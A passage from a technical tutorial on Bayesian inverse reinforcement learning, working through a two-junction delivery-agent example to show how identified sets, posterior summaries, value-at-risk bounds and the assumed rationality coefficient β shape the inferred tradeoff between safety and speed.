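| Dirichlet with both α's at 5 | 37% |
| Uniform on the exchange rate from 1 to 3 | 67% |

Econometricians call the range of values that fit the behaviour equally well the identified set. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that the prior on the parameter affects its posterior however much data there is, while the data eventually determine the set itself. A credible interval may also leave out values that fit perfectly. With a uniform prior, any 95% interval for the agent that never errs omits 5% of the range from 0.5 to 0.75. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that highest-density intervals leave out such values in large samples. They recommend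 reporting the credible interval together with an estimate of the identified set and information about the prior within it. For this agent, a report would give the range of 1 to 3 and say that the prior was uniform on w.

In practice the analyst also has to estimate the identified set from limited data. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) does this for the economists' counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. It uses the MCMC samples to build a credible set for the choice probabilities, then derives from it a credible set for the identified set. The result may be wider than necessary, but in large samples it does not depend on the shape of the prior.

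If the agent sometimes errs and β is known, you can infer the size of the difference between the Q-values from how often the agent makes each choice, so even a single junction eventually determines w. Anything that no choice tests, such as the fuel weight, remains uncertain. You can find such quantities by counting every observed choice twice and sampling again. Intervals that depend on the amount of data will narrow by about 30%, while intervals that reflect only the prior will hardly change.

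### Cells of weights with the same behaviour

The two junctions divide the possible weights into three cells, within each of which the best choices are the same.

| Weight on safety | Best road at the first junction | Best road at the second junction | Posterior probability after the 20 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Fast | Fast | 1% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Safe | Fast | 98% |
| Above 0.75 | Safe | Safe | 1% |

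The last column is for the fallible agent with β = 5. Its exchange rate is still uncertain by a factor of 2.5, but its best choices at both junctions are almost certain.

Any Markov decision process with a linear reward has such cells. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018), the cell of a policy is its behavioural equivalence class. It contains every w that satisfies

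w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b. Here μ(s, a) is the vector of expected discounted totals from taking a in s and then following the policy. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so on the simplex a cell is an interval for two objectives, a polygon for three, and a solid with flat faces for four. An analyst who picks the wrong weights from inside the right cell still gets a policy that loses nothing in that environment.

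Some demonstrations narrow the weights to a cell much faster than others. Brown and Niekum describe a grid of six white or grey squares in which the best policy goes around the grey square. A demonstration from one starting point shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two might be equal. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the detour takes extra steps, determines the cell completely.

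To narrow the weights further, the observer needs a different environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. This happens if a second environment offers a tradeoff that no combination of the first one's tradeoffs can reproduce. The safe road's totals minus the fast road's are (1, −1) at the first delivery junction and (1, −3) at the second, which is not a multiple of the first. A third junction, with a fast road worth (0, 1.5), would split the middle cell at w = 0.6.

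Larian and colleagues also compare kinds of feedback. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one shows that an action is better than all its alternatives. With unlimited queries, pairwise comparisons narrowed them more, because they can also rank two inferior trajectories.

The algorithm first selects environments that reveal different constraints, then selects feedback within them. In tests on ten gridworlds not used for teaching, the weights learned this way led to no loss of reward, while weights learned from feedback spread evenly over environments led to a substantial loss. The teacher in these tests never errs and knows the true weights. An observer who doesn't know them could not select environments as well, but can still look for situations with new tradeoffs.

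### The average weights or the most probable ones

Sometimes the analyst needs a single weight vector, usually to compute a policy. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss.

1. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights. Its average over the posterior is therefore its value under the average weights.
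2. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the optimal policy for the average weights. The best achievable value for each w does not depend on the policy chosen, so this policy also has the lowest expected loss.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any norm that combines the losses from different states, but the proof supports it only for a sum or weighted average of them. If only the worst state's loss counts, another policy can do better.

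Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean reward can imply behaviour the agent never showed. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert always takes the first action. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the second action in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the two leftmost states. The most probable reward gives the expert's policy under both priors.

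This could not happen if the agent never erred and the analyst saw its whole policy, because all the posterior probability would then lie in one cell, and the average of points in a cell stays inside it. In the chain, the Boltzmann likelihood gives some probability to rewards outside the cell, and these move the average outside it.

The posterior mean can also misdescribe the agent when partial behaviour fits two separate cells. For example, if the observer saw the agent choose the ring road over a road worth (0.5, 0.5) on all 20 trips, but did not see which branch it took next, the posterior has one peak near each end. Its mean, w = 0.5, is wrong about the agent because the best choice at that weight is the road the agent never took. Taking that road is still sensible for someone who must now act on the agent's behalf. It loses about 0.26 whichever peak is right, while committing to one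 branch of the ring road loses nothing half the time and about 0.62 the other half, or 0.31 on average.

An analyst can use the posterior average to decide what to do for an agent whose weights are uncertain. The posterior peak is the single weight vector that best explains the behaviour, given the prior. When the posterior has several peaks, neither describes it well, and the analyst should report each peak with its share of the probability.

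Choi and Kim's experiments favour the posterior's peak, its most probable weights, over its average for computing policies. They used gridworlds with 36 to 256 unknown weights and two priors. The peak gave the smaller loss in seven of eight comparisons, in one case 0.16 against 2.21. With a uniform prior, however, the average was closer to the true weights every time. These results do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the posterior is correct. The expert in the experiments was optimal, not a Boltzmann agent, and the average came from a slow sampler that may not have converged.

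### Bounding the loss of a policy

A policy with a low expected loss can still have a small chance of a very large loss. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the whole posterior to bound the value at risk of any policy, which is the loss that the policy has a stated probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding.

1. Draw weight vectors from the posterior.
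2. For each one, calculate the loss: the value of the best policy for those weights minus the value of the policy under test.
3. Sort the losses and take the 95th percentile, moved up a few places to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 495 samples, the 95th percentile is the 471st smallest loss, but the method uses the 478th to allow for sampling error. This allowance assumes that the samples are independent, so it is too small when samples in the chain are strongly correlated.

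For the delivery agent, always taking the safe road at the second junction has an expected loss of 0.53 and a 95% value at risk of 0.87. Always taking the fast road there has a 95% value at risk of zero.

The paper tested the method on 200 random gridworlds with perfect demonstrations. The 95% bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of them. On average it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older guarantee that doesn't use a posterior would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.94 average. When the demonstrator acted randomly a fifth of the time, the bounds were reliable only if the assumed β was low enough.

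In a driving simulation, the method ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The alternative in the table compares each policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's and assumes the worst possible weights.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature totals | 95% value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
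| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a policy that kept to the right had very different lane totals from the demonstrator's, and the alternative ranked the safest policy last. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three policies correctly because the posterior gives little probability to weights that reward particular lanes and ignore collisions.

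The paper also used the bound to improve a policy. A single demonstration on a small grid showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy for the most likely weights crossed red squares. The researchers then changed one action at a time, as long as each change lowered the 99% value at risk, and the resulting policy avoided red. If they had accepted more risk, the shorter route through red might have been better.

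### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the bound into a stopping rule. A robot asks for demonstrations until the 95% value at risk of its policy falls below a threshold the user chooses. They divide each loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, because losses in raw reward units are hard to interpret. A threshold of 0.3 then means the robot may lose at most 30% as much as a random policy would.

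They compared the value-at-risk rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other when the policy reproduces a held-out set of demonstrations. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 if the rule never stops too early and never fails to stop when the policy is good enough. In the two environments with discrete states, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Stopping when the policy no longer changed took fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged.

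The rule also tolerated some errors by the demonstrator, stopping too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as less than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Letting the robot choose the states to be demonstrated reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about 13%.

Eleven people then taught the robot in two of the environments, with a threshold of 0.3. The value-at-risk rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. The participants also rated the policies it produced higher on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

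A robot can have enough demonstrations to act well while its estimate of the tradeoff is still imprecise. Suppose the delivery agent's choices kept to the same proportions from the start. After eight deliveries, six safe and two fast, the probability that the safe road is the wrong choice at the first junction is about 6%, so the 95% rule requires more demonstrations. After 12 deliveries, nine safe and three fast, it is about 3%, which satisfies the rule. The 95% interval for the exchange rate still runs from 0.97 to 3.4 units of speed per unit of safety. An analyst who wants to know the exchange rate should therefore set a target for the width of that interval instead.

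## How the rationality coefficient changes the inferred weights

All the tradeoffs inferred so far assume β = 5. The delivery agent's 20 choices fit β = 2 or β = 10 equally well, but the inferred weights depend heavily on which value the analyst picks.

### The same choices under different values of β

At the first junction, the formula for the best-fitting weight was

w = 0.5 + log 3 / (2β) = 0.5 + 0.549/β.

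If β is below log 3 (about 1.1), the formula gives a weight above 1. Weights on the simplex cannot exceed 1, so the best permitted weight is 1.

The approximate standard deviation is one divided by the square root of the log-likelihood's curvature at its peak. Each choice adds (2β)² × 0.75 × 0.25 to the curvature, so 20 choices add up to 15β², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.258/β. The approximation works only when the peak is well inside the simplex, so it fails at β = 1 and is rough at β = 2. The intervals in the last column are exact and assume a uniform prior on w.

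| Assumed β | Best-fitting w | Units of speed per unit of safety | Approximate standard deviation of w | 95% interval for the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (edge) | No limit | – | 1.0 to 150 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 3.4 | 0.129 | 1.2 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 1.6 | 0.052 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 1.25 | 0.026 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Towards infinity | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The estimates differ because β affects how often an agent takes the road it values less. At β = 10, an agent with w = 0.775 would take the fast road only 0.4% of the time, so five fast trips in 20 are plausible only if the agent finds the two roads almost equally good. At β = 2, the same agent would take the fast road by mistake on a quarter of its trips, so the five fast trips are compatible with a strong preference for safety.

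The quality of the fit does not help the analyst choose between these explanations. The estimates for β = 2, 5 and 10 all predict exactly 75% safe choices, and even the one for β = 1 predicts 73%. (Choices at other junctions can help to determine β, which is the subject of the next section.)

The inferred ranking of the two objectives barely depends on β. The posterior probability that w exceeds 0.5 is 98% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 2, 5 and 10. The inferred strength of the preference depends much more on β. The probability that the agent would give up more than two units of speed for a unit of safety falls from 87% at β = 1 to 81% at β = 2, 17% at β = 5 and 0.04% at β = 10.

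Predictions for new situations vary just as much. At the second junction, where the fast road is worth three units of speed, the best-fitting weights predict that the agent will take the safe road 73% of the time if β = 1, 55% if β = 2, 6% if β = 5 and 0.04% if β = 10.

More deliveries at the first junction do not correct a wrong β. If the agent's true coefficient is β and the analyst assumes β̂, the estimate approaches

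0.5 + (β/β̂)(w − 0.5),

or the edge of the simplex if this lies outside it. Assuming twice the true β therefore halves the estimate's distance from 0.5. Suppose the agent has w = 0.775 and β = 2, and the analyst assumes 5. The true exchange rate is 3.4, which the interval of 1.1 to 2.7 already misses after 20 deliveries. The narrower interval from 2,000 deliveries, 1.50 to 1.63, only makes the analyst more certain of a wrong answer.

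Observing a different kind of choice does help, even if the assumed β is still wrong. Suppose the analyst watches this agent equally often at both junctions, for long enough that chance no longer matters. The best-fitting exchange rate is then 5.4 if the analyst assumes β = 1, and 2.9 if the assumed β is 5 or 10. Both estimates are still wrong, but they are much closer to the true rate of 3.4 than the estimates from the first junction alone. The second junction helps because the agent's w is only slightly above 0.75, the value at which it would be indifferent between the two roads there. An agent near indifference takes each road about half the time whatever its β, so the analyst can infer from a nearly even split that w is roughly 0.75.

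### β has units

β changes with the units of the rewards, as in the earlier example of measuring safety in larger units. The discount factor matters in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, each road at the first junction would be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2 instead of 1. The difference between the roads would double, which has the same effect on the choices as doubling β. At β = 5 the best-fitting w would then be 0.555, the table's value for β = 10. An analyst who does not know whether the agent plans for about 10 steps or about 20 is therefore as uncertain about the tradeoff as one who does not know whether β is 5 or 10.

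For the same reason, an analyst cannot simply copy a value of β from another study. Bajgar and colleagues generated demonstrations with β = 3 in a spacecraft-landing game where the penalty for crashing is 100 points, so a pilot with that β would almost never choose to crash. At the delivery junction, where the roads differ by at most one unit, an agent with the same β makes frequent mistakes.

β is easier to judge when converted into a concrete quantity. One such quantity is how much better one option must be than another for the agent to choose it three times in four. This is log 3 / β, or 0.55 units at β = 2, 0.22 at β = 5 and 0.11 at β = 10. Another is the average loss from the agent's mistakes, which is the margin in Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the Boltzmann likelihood. For the best-fitting weights in the table, the delivery agent loses an average of 0.14 units per trip at β =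 2, 0.055 at β = 5 and 0.027 at β = 10. An analyst who can rule out some of these losses can narrow the range of β, then report the exchange rate at both ends.

Many studies do not make this choice explicitly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods of learning rewards from human feedback treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual formula leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This only fixes the units if the reward can take any scale, but on the simplex it is a strong assumption, because it implies that even an agent that cared only about safety would take the fast road on 27% of its trips.

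### When a wrong β leaves the tradeoff intact

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with soft Q-values and let the weight vector have any length up to a limit. Only the product of β and the weights affects the choices, so a wrong β just rescales the inferred weights. If an analyst assumes β = 5 for the agent with β = 2 and weights (0.775, 0.225), then with enough evidence from both junctions they would infer weights of (0.31, 0.09). These are 40% of the true weights, and their ratio is still 3.4.

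The analyst would still misjudge how well the agent performs. Under the assumed β, the agent's choices look more random than expected for its true reward. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows no faster than the square of the relative error in β, and that more demonstrations do not remove it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the Boltzmann model is robust to an error of any size in β, which seems to contradict the table. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this robustness even for an agent whose β varies with its reward function. But both papers evaluate an inferred reward by how it ranks policies, and this ranking differs from the exchange rate in two ways.

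First, a ranking can be correct even when the exchange rate is wrong. At the first junction, policies differ only in how often they take the safe road, and every w above 0.5 gives the same ranking. All the finite values of β in the table therefore rank the policies correctly, although their exchange rates range from 1.25 to infinity.

Second, Skalse and Abate's result requires every rescaled reward to stay within the set of rewards the analyst allows. The simplex violates this condition, because multiplying a weight vector by 0.4 makes its entries sum to 0.4 instead of 1. With evidence from both junctions and β fixed at 5, no weights on the simplex reproduce the behaviour of the agent with β = 2. The best fit is w = 0.743, just below the tie at 0.75, so it ranks the fast road first at the second junction, where the agent prefers the safe one.

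To keep a wrong β from distorting the exchange rate, an analyst can therefore let the length of the weight vector vary during inference, then rescale the weights to sum to one. This works only if the evidence determines every weight. Choices at the first junction alone determine only the difference between the two weights, so the prior on length would determine their ratio.

A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in it can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and they note that restricting the set of rewards may avoid it. Using named objectives restricts the set but does not remove the problem altogether. At the delivery junctions, both roads give their rewards evenly over time, so the discount factor only rescales them. Suppose instead that the fast road gives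 one unit of speed at once and the safe road gives one unit of safety after ten steps. If the agent has a discount factor of 0.95 and takes each road half the time, its exchange rate is 1.7, but an analyst who assumed 0.9 would infer 2.9. Changing β would not correct this error, because the estimate does not depend on β when the agent takes both roads equally often.

### Fitting β compared with assuming it

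*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it matters to get β right. The experiments used 10 by 10 grids with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. The unknown reward had one weight per colour, and the weight vector always had length one, so its scale could not compensate for an error in β. The researchers approximated the set of possible vectors with 1,000 points so that they could calculate the posterior directly.

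The robot learned from three types of feedback:

- demonstrations, in which a person moves through the grid
- comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories
- emergency stops, in which a person sees the robot's planned trajectory and chooses when to stop it.

To calibrate β before inferring an unknown reward, they gave the person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and calculated the β that made this feedback most probable. They then collected five pieces of feedback on the unknown reward and compared the results of interpreting them with the fitted β, a default of 1, and the true β.

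Their main measure was regret, calculated for the policy that is optimal under the posterior mean reward. Regret is 0 if this policy does as well as possible under the true reward and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour.

With simulated Boltzmann agents, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average and led to nearly the same regret as the true β. The default β did much worse when the true β was well below 1, but did little harm when it was above 1.

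The simulations also included people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β reduced regret for people who undervalued the future and for people who attended mostly to the extremes of an experience. When both biases were present, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a driving simulator with collisions and lane preferences as features, fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases.

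As expected, for people who undervalued the future, a default of 0.5 came closer to the fitted β's performance than a default of 1 did, and a default of 5 did worse than 1.

β also affects which questions a robot should ask. Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback for reliable people, but comparisons were more informative for unreliable ones, even when a person was equally reliable at both. A careless person who can do anything will often do something that reveals little, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that both bear on the unknown reward. In one simulation, people were unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and reliable at comparisons (β = 10). The correct values then mattered a great deal for choosing the questions. When the default was too high for every type of feedback, the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

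The researchers then ran a user study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β on the other four and then inferred the remaining one as if they did not know it.

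| Feedback | Result of fitting β instead of assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| The robot chooses between the two | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the value of β mattered less there. The 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials from the same person are probably similar. If the tests treated the trials as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

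The calibration is also difficult to repeat outside a laboratory. It requires people to pursue a reward that someone else sets, and they may be more or less careful when they pursue their own goals. An analyst who studies existing records of behaviour cannot run it.

### Assuming a signal that is not there

Jeon and colleagues tested a wrong value for a different coefficient, β₀, which describes how reliably a person picks the better type of feedback. The ordinary β describes the choice made within a type. In their grid, the person can correct the robot's route around some lava or switch the robot off, and this choice is evidence about the reward.

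The simulations covered people with β₀ of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 and robots that assumed values from 0 to 10, with results averaged over 50 reward functions. When the true β₀ was 0 and the robot assumed a positive value, its beliefs moved far from the correct ones and its expected regret was high. A person with a β₀ of 0 picks the type of feedback at random, so the robot drew conclusions from noise. For people with a true β₀ of 2.5 or more, assuming a wrong value hardly changed the robot's beliefs.

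The true β₀ did not always give the lowest expected regret. This can happen because the regret measure averages the regret of acting on each reward in the posterior, instead of using the regret of the single policy that is best for the posterior as a whole. A sharper posterior can score better even when it overstates the evidence, so the experiment does not show that a wrong β₀ gives a better estimate of the reward.

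The ordinary β has a similar problem at zero. A delivery agent with β = 0 would split its trips evenly whatever its weights. An analyst who assumed any positive β would infer, with more confidence after every trip, that the agent values both objectives equally (w = 0.5).

### Whether to guess low

Ghosal and colleagues advise analysts who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions and their experiments.

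The delivery agent is a counterexample to Proposition 1, which states that if the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood for every assumed β. If the proposition were true, guessing β too low would do no harm with a perfect agent. Suppose the delivery agent has w = 0.6, never errs, and takes the safe road on all 20 trips. For any positive, finite β the analyst assumes, P(safe) rises with w, so the likelihood, P(safe)²⁰, peaks at w = 1 instead of 0.6. At β = 1, these choices are about 300 times as probable at w = 1 as at w = 0.6.

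The proof wrongly omits the normalising sum. It also assumes that a weight that makes the safe road the best option must maximise that road's value. At w = 0.6 the safe road is the best option, but its value is 0.6, and other weights give it a higher value.

Proposition 2 is that a higher assumed β always makes the robot more confident. This is true of the 15 safe choices and five fast ones, where the standard deviation is roughly 0.258/β. It is false for the agent that never errs:

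| Assumed β | Posterior mean of w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Towards infinity | 0.75 | 0.14 |

As β goes to infinity, the posterior becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1, which is all we can infer from these choices if the agent never errs. Low values of β instead concentrate the posterior far from 0.6. At a low β, even an agent with a strong preference should make some mistakes, so 20 trips without one look like evidence of an extreme preference.

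Proposition 3 is correct and explains most of the danger of assuming too high a β. Each mistake by the agent counts against its true reward, and the penalty grows exponentially with the assumed β. If the delivery agent's true weight is w = 0.775 and the analyst assumes β = 10, the five fast trips make the true weight 12 million times less probable than w = 0.555.

Assuming too low a β does less harm when there are few observed choices. Suppose the agent has w = 0.61 and β = 5, and the analyst assumes β = 2. After 20 deliveries, the 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from 1.2 to 40, which includes the true value of 1.6 only because the interval is so wide. After 2,000 deliveries with the same split, the interval would be about 3.0 to 4.0, which excludes the true value.

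Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern in gridworlds. They used experts with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and ran inference on each expert with all four values. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, compared with the expert. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, they concluded that guessing slightly low was better than guessing high. Like regret, this measure concerns which actions are best and does not test whether the weights are in the right proportion.

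The distinction matters because, in experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating β barely affected regret but increased the squared error in the weights. They suggest this is because adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged, but that fails when some routes are longer than others. A more general explanation is that many weight vectors share the same best policy. At the first junction, an estimate of 0.775 leads to the same road as the true 0.61, so the regret there is zero.

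At the second junction, the same error would lead the analyst, using w = 0.775, to choose the safe road for an agent that prefers the fast one, losing 3 − 4 × 0.61 = 0.56 units. The opposite mistake loses less here. If the agent has w = 0.775 and β = 2, and the analyst assumes β = 5 and infers w = 0.61, the analyst would choose the fast road and lose only 4 × 0.775 − 3 = 0.10 units. The comparison could reverse at a junction where the two roads tie at a different value of w. Guessing β too low can therefore protect against bad choices in familiar situations, but it offers no general protection in new ones, and it misstates the exchange rate in both.

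*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures error in the reward itself because a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in a new environment. Low regret in one environment therefore does not guarantee low regret in another. The paper proves that an almost correct model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a constructed case in which the person deviates from the model on exactly the actions in the data.

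They also prove a more reassuring result for models whose log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average mismatch between the assumed and true choice probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The delivery agent satisfies the condition, but the bound is too loose to be useful there. If the agent has w = 0.775 and β = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 5, the mismatch is 0.19 and c is 0.66. The bound allows an error of about 0.75 in w, which covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The actual error is 0.165, which changes the exchange rate from 3.4 to 1.6.

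## Estimating the rationality coefficient together with the weights

If an agent has faced varied enough tradeoffs, its choices can determine β and the weights together, so the analyst does not always have to assume a value for β. But Bajgar and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that most current Bayesian IRL methods need the designer to specify β, and they left joint inference to future work.

### Two junctions and two unknowns

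The log-odds of the safe road are log(P(safe) / P(fast)). Under the Boltzmann likelihood they equal β times the difference between the roads' Q-values. Call them a at the first junction and b at the second:

a = β(2w − 1)

b = β(4w − 3)

The first junction alone gives one equation for two unknowns, so for every large enough β there is a w that fits. With both junctions, the analyst can double the first equation and subtract the second, which eliminates w:

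2a − b = β(4w − 2) − β(4w − 3) = β.

The first equation then gives w = 0.5 + a/(2β).

Suppose the delivery agent takes the safe road 75% of the time at the first junction and 5.7% of the time at the second. Then a = log 3 = 1.10 and b = log(0.057/0.943) = −2.81, so β = 2.20 + 2.81 = 5.0 and w = 0.5 + 1.10/10 = 0.61.

If the analyst fixes β at the wrong value instead, the two junctions imply different weights:

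| Assumed β | w from the first junction | w from the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.68 |

An analyst who pools the data may miss this. With β = 2 and equal numbers of trips, the best single weight is 0.54. It predicts 54% safe choices at the first junction and 16% at the second, and fits both poorly. It is worth estimating the weights separately for each kind of situation before combining them.

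After 100 deliveries at each junction in these proportions, w has a standard deviation of about 0.016, only 2% more than if the analyst had known that β was 5. The increase is small because an error in β moves the two estimates of w in opposite directions. β is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.2, while the interval for the exchange rate is about 1.4 to 1.8 units of speed per unit of safety.

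The junctions have to differ enough. If the fast road at the second junction were worth 1.1 units of speed instead of 3, the equations would still have a unique solution, but the analyst would need about 170 times as many deliveries to estimate β(1 − w) as precisely.

### One vector with a free length

The calculation is simpler in terms of the product θ = βw, a non-negative vector with no fixed total. The entries of θ sum to β, and dividing θ by β gives w. For the delivery agent, θ is (3.05, 1.95).

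In these terms the log-odds are linear:

a = θ₁ − θ₂

b = θ₁ − 3θ₂

The coefficients are the differences between the roads' totals, (1, −1) and (1, −3). Twice the first minus the second is (1, 1), so 2a − b equals θ₁ + θ₂, which is β.

In larger problems the analyst can let the scale of the weight vector vary, as described earlier, and take the sum of the weights in each sample as β. This works because multiplying every reward by β multiplies the optimal Q-values by β. The method also works for soft Q-values.

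*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves a general condition for competitive games between two players who choose with Boltzmann-like randomness. Once the length of the weight vector is fixed, the players' behaviour determines both the weights and the temperature, 1/β, if and only if the tradeoffs in the game are varied enough to determine every entry of the vector and the players do not choose uniformly at random. If the delivery agent chose uniformly at both junctions, β would be 0 and w could be anything.

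The analyst may not need every entry of θ. In the earlier example, the agent might also care about fuel, but every road uses the same amount. The two junctions still determine θ₁ and θ₂, and therefore the exchange rate between safety and speed. They don't determine the fuel entry, so β and all three weights remain unknown. An analyst who reports only the weights would make the evidence look weaker than it is.

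### Why some papers call β unidentifiable

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, because β is otherwise not identifiable. This applies to rewards that can have any scale, since doubling such a reward and halving β leaves θ and every choice probability unchanged. It does not contradict the two-junction calculation, because weights on the simplex must sum to one and so cannot be doubled.

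The simplex fixes the scale of the weights by convention, and another convention would give a different β. If the squares of the weights had to sum to one, the delivery agent's β would be 3.6 instead of 5, but its exchange rate would still be 1.56. An analyst therefore can't tell from choices, in absolute terms, whether an agent is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones, but doesn't need to know this to estimate the exchange rate.

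Virk and colleagues' experiments illustrate this, although they present them as evidence that assuming the wrong temperature is harmful. They simulated random games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2, and drew 10,000 samples from each game. The average error in the weight vector was 0.12 when they estimated the temperature, 0.14 when they knew it, 0.50 when they assumed 1, and 1.04 when they assumed 4. But the true vector had length one, and their method multiplies its estimate by the assumed temperature. Assuming 1 or 4 instead of 2 therefore halves or doubles the estimated vector, which would produce errors of about 0.5 or 1 even if every ratio between the weights were right.

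The absolute scale of the weights matters when comparing or adding up different people's preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates each person's weights θ and, by maximum likelihood, their rationality coefficient β, then divides the estimated θ by the estimated β. Both terms in its error bound have the estimated β in the denominator, so the result is unreliable for people who choose almost at random, whose β is close to zero.

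A sum-to-one constraint is also not always enough to identify β. The Dirichlet prior that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf placed on state rewards imposes such a constraint. Suppose a problem has two states and never ends, the rewards are (0.8, 0.2) and β = 5, so that θ = (4, 1). Adding one to both entries gives (5, 2), which means rewards of about (0.71, 0.29) and β = 7. The agent collects the extra reward at every step whatever it does, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Any preference between the two explanations must therefore come from the prior. Named objectives avoid this problem unless their totals add up to the same number whatever the agent does.

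### A prior for both unknowns

There is a convenient prior that works in either set of coordinates. Give each entry θᵢ an independent gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1) exp(−λθᵢ), with the same rate λ for every entry. Now substitute θᵢ = βwᵢ and multiply by the Jacobian of this change of coordinates, which is β^(k − 1) for k objectives. The joint density of w and β is proportional to

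[β^(α₁ + … + α_k − 1) exp(−λβ)] × [w₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × w_k^(α_k − 1)].

The first bracket is a gamma density for β, and the second is a Dirichlet density for w. So independent gamma priors with a common rate on the entries of θ are equivalent to a Dirichlet prior on w and an independent gamma prior on β. Among independent priors on the entries, only gamma distributions with a common rate make w and β independent.

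The identity has two drawbacks. First, the α's that set the prior on w also set the standard deviation of β relative to its mean. A uniform prior on w makes every α equal to 1, so the standard deviation of β is 71% of its mean with two objectives but only 32% with ten. An analyst who is less certain about β should give w and β separate priors. Second, whether the rates are equal depends on the units of the objectives. Measuring safety in units ten times as large divides the rate for θ₁ by ten, and w and β are no longer independent.

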